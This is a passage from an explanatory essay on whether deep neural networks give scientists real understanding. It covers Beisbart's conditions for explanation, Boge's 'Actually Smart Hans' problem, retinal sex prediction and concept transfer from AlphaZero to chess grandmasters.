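Nobody has such a rule for recognising handwritten digits. People know the correct answers for the pictures they have labelled, a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. They know even less about the function the trained network computes, because they can describe it only as whatever the network does.

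Schelling's model differs from a network in a similar way. Schelling chose its rules, so people can reason from them. For example, if households needed only 10% of their neighbours to be like them, few would move. Nobody chose the corresponding rules in a trained network. Räz and Beisbart add that heat maps don't reveal these rules, since each map describes a single picture and some kinds of map hardly depend on what the network has learned.

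Their conclusion depends on what "understanding" means. If it means learning about some connections in the world, they agree that a network people don't understand can provide it, but they consider this a weak claim. If it means being able to explain why something happens, they argue that people's current understanding of networks is not enough.

Deep Patient shows how much the two meanings differ. Sullivan says the model explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. That is worth knowing, but it is only about prediction. Unlike Schelling's model, which describes a possible cause of segregation, Deep Patient doesn't describe a possible cause of schizophrenia.

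### Five conditions for an explanation

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, published in 2025, works out what people would need to know. He imagines a scientist who can train a network and read its output but has not studied how it works. Suppose that the network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. According to Beisbart, the scientist understands why the storm happened only if five conditions hold:

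- There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm and contains something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, without irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central points.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different weather.
- The scientist has good grounds for accepting it.

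Beisbart drew these conditions from several competing theories of understanding, so that his verdict would not depend on any one of them.

His main example is a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather around the globe. The researchers put almost no meteorology into them, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Each forecast amounts to an argument:

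1. The earlier measurements had these values.
2. Later values depend on earlier ones in the way the network computes.
3. So the later values will be these.

The second statement may be true, but it isn't a known law and doesn't mention a cause or mechanism. A conventional forecast also requires an enormous computation, but its programmers built in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and explain many things besides the weather. The network may have learned something equivalent, or may only have picked up patterns in past weather.

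A stone falls about 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. A program could store these three distances in a list, or it could calculate them as 4.9 × t², where t is the time in seconds. Only the formula expresses a law, but someone who saw just those three outputs could not tell which program had produced them.

Beisbart concludes that a network may contain an explanation, but the scientists who use it typically don't know whether it does. The other conditions then fail too, because people can't accept, justify or reason with an explanation they don't have. At most they can believe that the network contains one, much as a guest can trust that a friend knows where the party is.

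One apparent exception is a network that Lemos and colleagues trained in 2023 on the orbits of bodies in the solar system. By fitting formulas to the network's internal values, they recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of the bodies. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed certain parts of the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

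### Learning from many runs

Scientists can learn more by running a model repeatedly with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) discuss a random forest trained to reproduce the Earth's monthly temperatures. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human influence on the atmosphere's energy balance, which supports the conclusion that human activity is at least part of the cause. Beisbart accepts that networks can contribute to understanding in this way.

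The method can also mislead. Suppose a network predicts storms from barometer readings. Lowering the reading in the input makes the network predict a storm, but moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause one. The reading and the storm both depend on air pressure, which the network never received. To rule out such cases, scientists must already know a good deal about the causes. Even when the method works, it identifies a cause without showing how that cause produces its effect.

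The barometer example also shows that link uncertainty is ambiguous. Sailors have excellent evidence that a falling barometer precedes storms. If such evidence is enough for a strong link, a model can have a strong link and still explain nothing, which is Beisbart's objection. Sullivan seems to also require evidence that the causes or dependencies in the model are at work in the world. But people can look for that evidence only once they know which dependencies the model contains. Reducing link uncertainty in this stricter sense therefore requires some understanding of the model, which brings Sullivan's position closer to that of her critics.

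However, Beisbart does not think people need to follow every step, just as they don't need to with a climate simulation. For most networks, they lack a description of what the network does with the information about the weather, the patient or the mole.

### What do the parameters stand for?

Florian Boge gave a related argument in 2022. In an ordinary scientific model, the symbols have meanings. The equation

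x'' + 2γx' + ω²x = 0

can describe a weight bouncing on a spring. Then x is the weight's position, x' and x'' are its velocity and acceleration, γ measures friction, and ω depends on how stiff the spring is. The same equation can describe the rise and fall of a chemical's concentration, but a scientist who uses it that way has to say what γ and ω mean in the new case.

The inputs and output of a network have meanings too. In the small network for exclusive or, x1 and x2 could represent the truth of two statements or the positions of two switches, but nobody has to decide what a weight of -2 means in either case. Boge calls networks instrumental because most of their parts can work without representing anything in the world. A model can be unrealistic without having this limitation. Schelling's model leaves out nearly everything about a city, but each of its parts represents something in a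 city, so people can ask whether the city works that way.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing networks with linear regression. In a regression that predicts blood pressure from age and weight, each coefficient measures how much the prediction changes with age or with weight. Duede argues that scientists have no general grounds for reading a network's units and weights this way. They may treat a network only as a highly idealised model, which represents its subject as a whole while most of its parts correspond to nothing in particular.

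Neither argument rules out discovering meanings later. Researchers have found units that respond to snow or trees, and the Lemos network had internal values that matched forces. But in each case people had to do research to establish the match, and it holds only for the network they studied.

### Three steps from a network to a particle

Boge thinks scientists can reach understanding with the help of a network if they take three further steps:

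1. They decide what the inputs and outputs mean before training.
2. They establish what the trained network represents, given those meanings.
3. They use other knowledge to connect this with the mechanism that produced the data.

His example is the search for new particles at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. When particles collide, detectors record electrical signals. Physicists interpret these as deposits of energy and reconstruct the paths and momentum of the particles that left them. They also simulate collisions with and without the particle they are looking for, and label the results "signal" and "background". All this is part of the first step, which already draws on a great deal of physics.

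In the second step, they train the network to tell signal from background. If they use equal numbers of each and the network's output s is an accurate probability, then

s / (1 - s) = (probability of such data from signal) / (probability of such data from background)

An output of 0.8 means that signal collisions produce such data four times as often as background collisions do. Physicists can say that the network represents this ratio without knowing what any of its weights mean.

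The third step is to interpret real collisions. Suppose that known processes should produce 1,000 collisions that look like signal, and the detector records 1,160. Chance typically shifts such a count by about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 160 is about five times the usual fluctuation. Physicists would take that seriously as a sign of a new particle. But the explanation for the excess would come from the theory that predicts the particle, not from the network, which helped physicists find something they could already describe.

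### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Researchers can sometimes identify which physical quantities a network relies on. In one of the studies that Boge discusses, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise a hypothetical particle, the Z′. The raw measurements don't include the mass of a particle that has decayed, but physicists can calculate it from the energies and momenta of the particles it decayed into. To test whether the network used this mass, the researchers reweighted the collisions so that every mass counted equally. If 300 collisions had one mass and 100 had another, each of the 300 would count a third as much as each of the 100.

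In one version of the simulation, this reduced the network to guessing. In another, where the particle interacted unequally with left-handed and right-handed particles, the network still did somewhat better than guessing until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons flew off.

Iten and colleagues (2020) got an even clearer result with a network called SciNet, which compressed a pendulum's past positions into three numbers and used them to predict its motion. One number matched the pendulum's damping and another matched the constant for the force that pulls it back. The third hardly varied, because two were enough to predict the motion.

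These researchers already had the concepts of mass and damping, so they knew what to compare the networks with. Boge worries about cases in which nobody has the right concept. He names the problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. A network that relies on snow to recognise wolves is also using an unintended cue. An "Actually Smart Hans" would succeed by detecting a real and general feature of the world that people could not yet recognise or describe. In Boge's terms, the network would have a functional concept proxy with no matching human concept.

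Physics offers a partial precedent. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Rydberg found a formula for the colours of light that atoms give off. For hydrogen, it is

1/λ = R × (1/n² - 1/m²)

where λ is the wavelength, R is a constant, and n and m are whole numbers with m larger than n. With n = 2 and m = 3, it gives 656 nanometres, the red line of hydrogen. Rydberg had no concept of an electron moving between energy levels, which explains why whole numbers appear. Niels Bohr introduced that idea in 1913 and said that the formula had influenced him. Bohr could at least read the formula and wonder about the whole numbers. Scientists who had only a network that predicted the same wavelengths would have had less to go on.

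Protein folding may be a modern example. In an international test in 2020, AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins as accurately as laboratory experiments in about two thirds of cases. Earlier that year, a staff member at the protein-folding game Foldit wrote that the previous version "hasn't directly increased our understanding of how protein sequence relates to structure". But AlphaFold may not rely on anything for which people have no concept. It might combine familiar facts about chemistry and evolution in a way that nobody has traced.

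Boge grants that the problem need not arise. In 2022 he expected it mainly where a network trained without labels discovers something unexpected that people need a radically new theory to explain. His later version is broader, requiring only that the feature be useful, widespread in the data and hard for people to recognise.

### Telling a person's sex from the retina

A case from medicine seemed to fit this description. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The network could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no way to do this from retinal photographs. People had supplied the labels, so the case also shows that a network can learn an unfamiliar feature even when the classes are familiar.

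In 2021 Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues narrowed down where the information was, using a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and then averages the scores. It did about as well as a standard network, so the differences had to be visible in small areas. Patches from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, mostly counted towards "male". Patches from the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision, mostly counted towards "female". The study did not identify what in these patches differed between the sexes.

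Parsa Delavari and colleagues went further in 2023. They looked at heat maps and similar pictures for their own network and listed 14 ways men's and women's retinas might differ. Nine of the 14 showed a significant difference in new photographs, and five of those nine held up in another set. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

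The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the doctors had done no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's, but afterwards they did significantly better.

This weakens the retina as an example of Boge's problem. Doctors already had the concepts of a vessel, a branch and a dark area, but had never thought to use them for this purpose. The same thing happened with exponents and the network for modular multiplication. Delavari's method also partly avoids the faults of heat maps, because the researchers used the maps only to get ideas, which they then tested on other pictures.

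However, the tests compared men's eyes with women's, so they don't show how much of a network's accuracy comes from the five features. Other features might contribute, including some that nobody has described. The results also don't explain why the eyes differ, so in Beisbart's terms, the doctors have learned about a connection but still need an explanation.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Chess is a more direct test of whether people can learn concepts that only a network has. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns in the network's internal activity (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

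Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have, as they describe in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns, without deciding beforehand what the patterns should mean, and kept those that were both new and teachable. They counted a concept as teachable if another network could learn it from examples. They then illustrated each concept with chess positions and AlphaZero's solutions to them.

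Four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved positions without help, then studied positions together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions than before.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and small. Even if the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice with unusual positions. So the result is more convincing as evidence that such teaching is feasible than as a measure of how well it works.

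It does count against the most pessimistic reading of Boge, that people would be stuck if a network had a concept they lacked. He expected networks to be poor teachers because they can't explain themselves sensibly. But the grandmasters learned from examples without an explanation in words, as people do with many ordinary concepts.

But the researchers had deliberately chosen concepts that were easy to teach, so the study provides little evidence about the ones they discarded. The players were also among the best in the world, and the test measured whether they found AlphaZero's moves. A player might pass by developing a feel for such positions, without being able to say why the moves are good. That would not meet Beisbart's conditions, which require an explanation that the person can state and reason with.

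Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a reason to expect this difficulty in science as well. He argues that networks often do understand things, if understanding means having an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. But he calls this understanding "fractured" because it doesn't use symbols that correspond to the parts of the system being modeled, doesn't explicitly reduce that system to simpler principles, and does little to unify different phenomena. If he is right, scientists who extract a network's knowledge will still have to put it into a form that other scientists can use.

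They will also face link uncertainty, which the grandmasters did not. The rules of chess are completely known, and AlphaZero analyses the same board on which people play. A biologist who learned a new concept from a network's predictions about cells would still have to find out by experiment whether it described the cells or only how the laboratory had photographed them.
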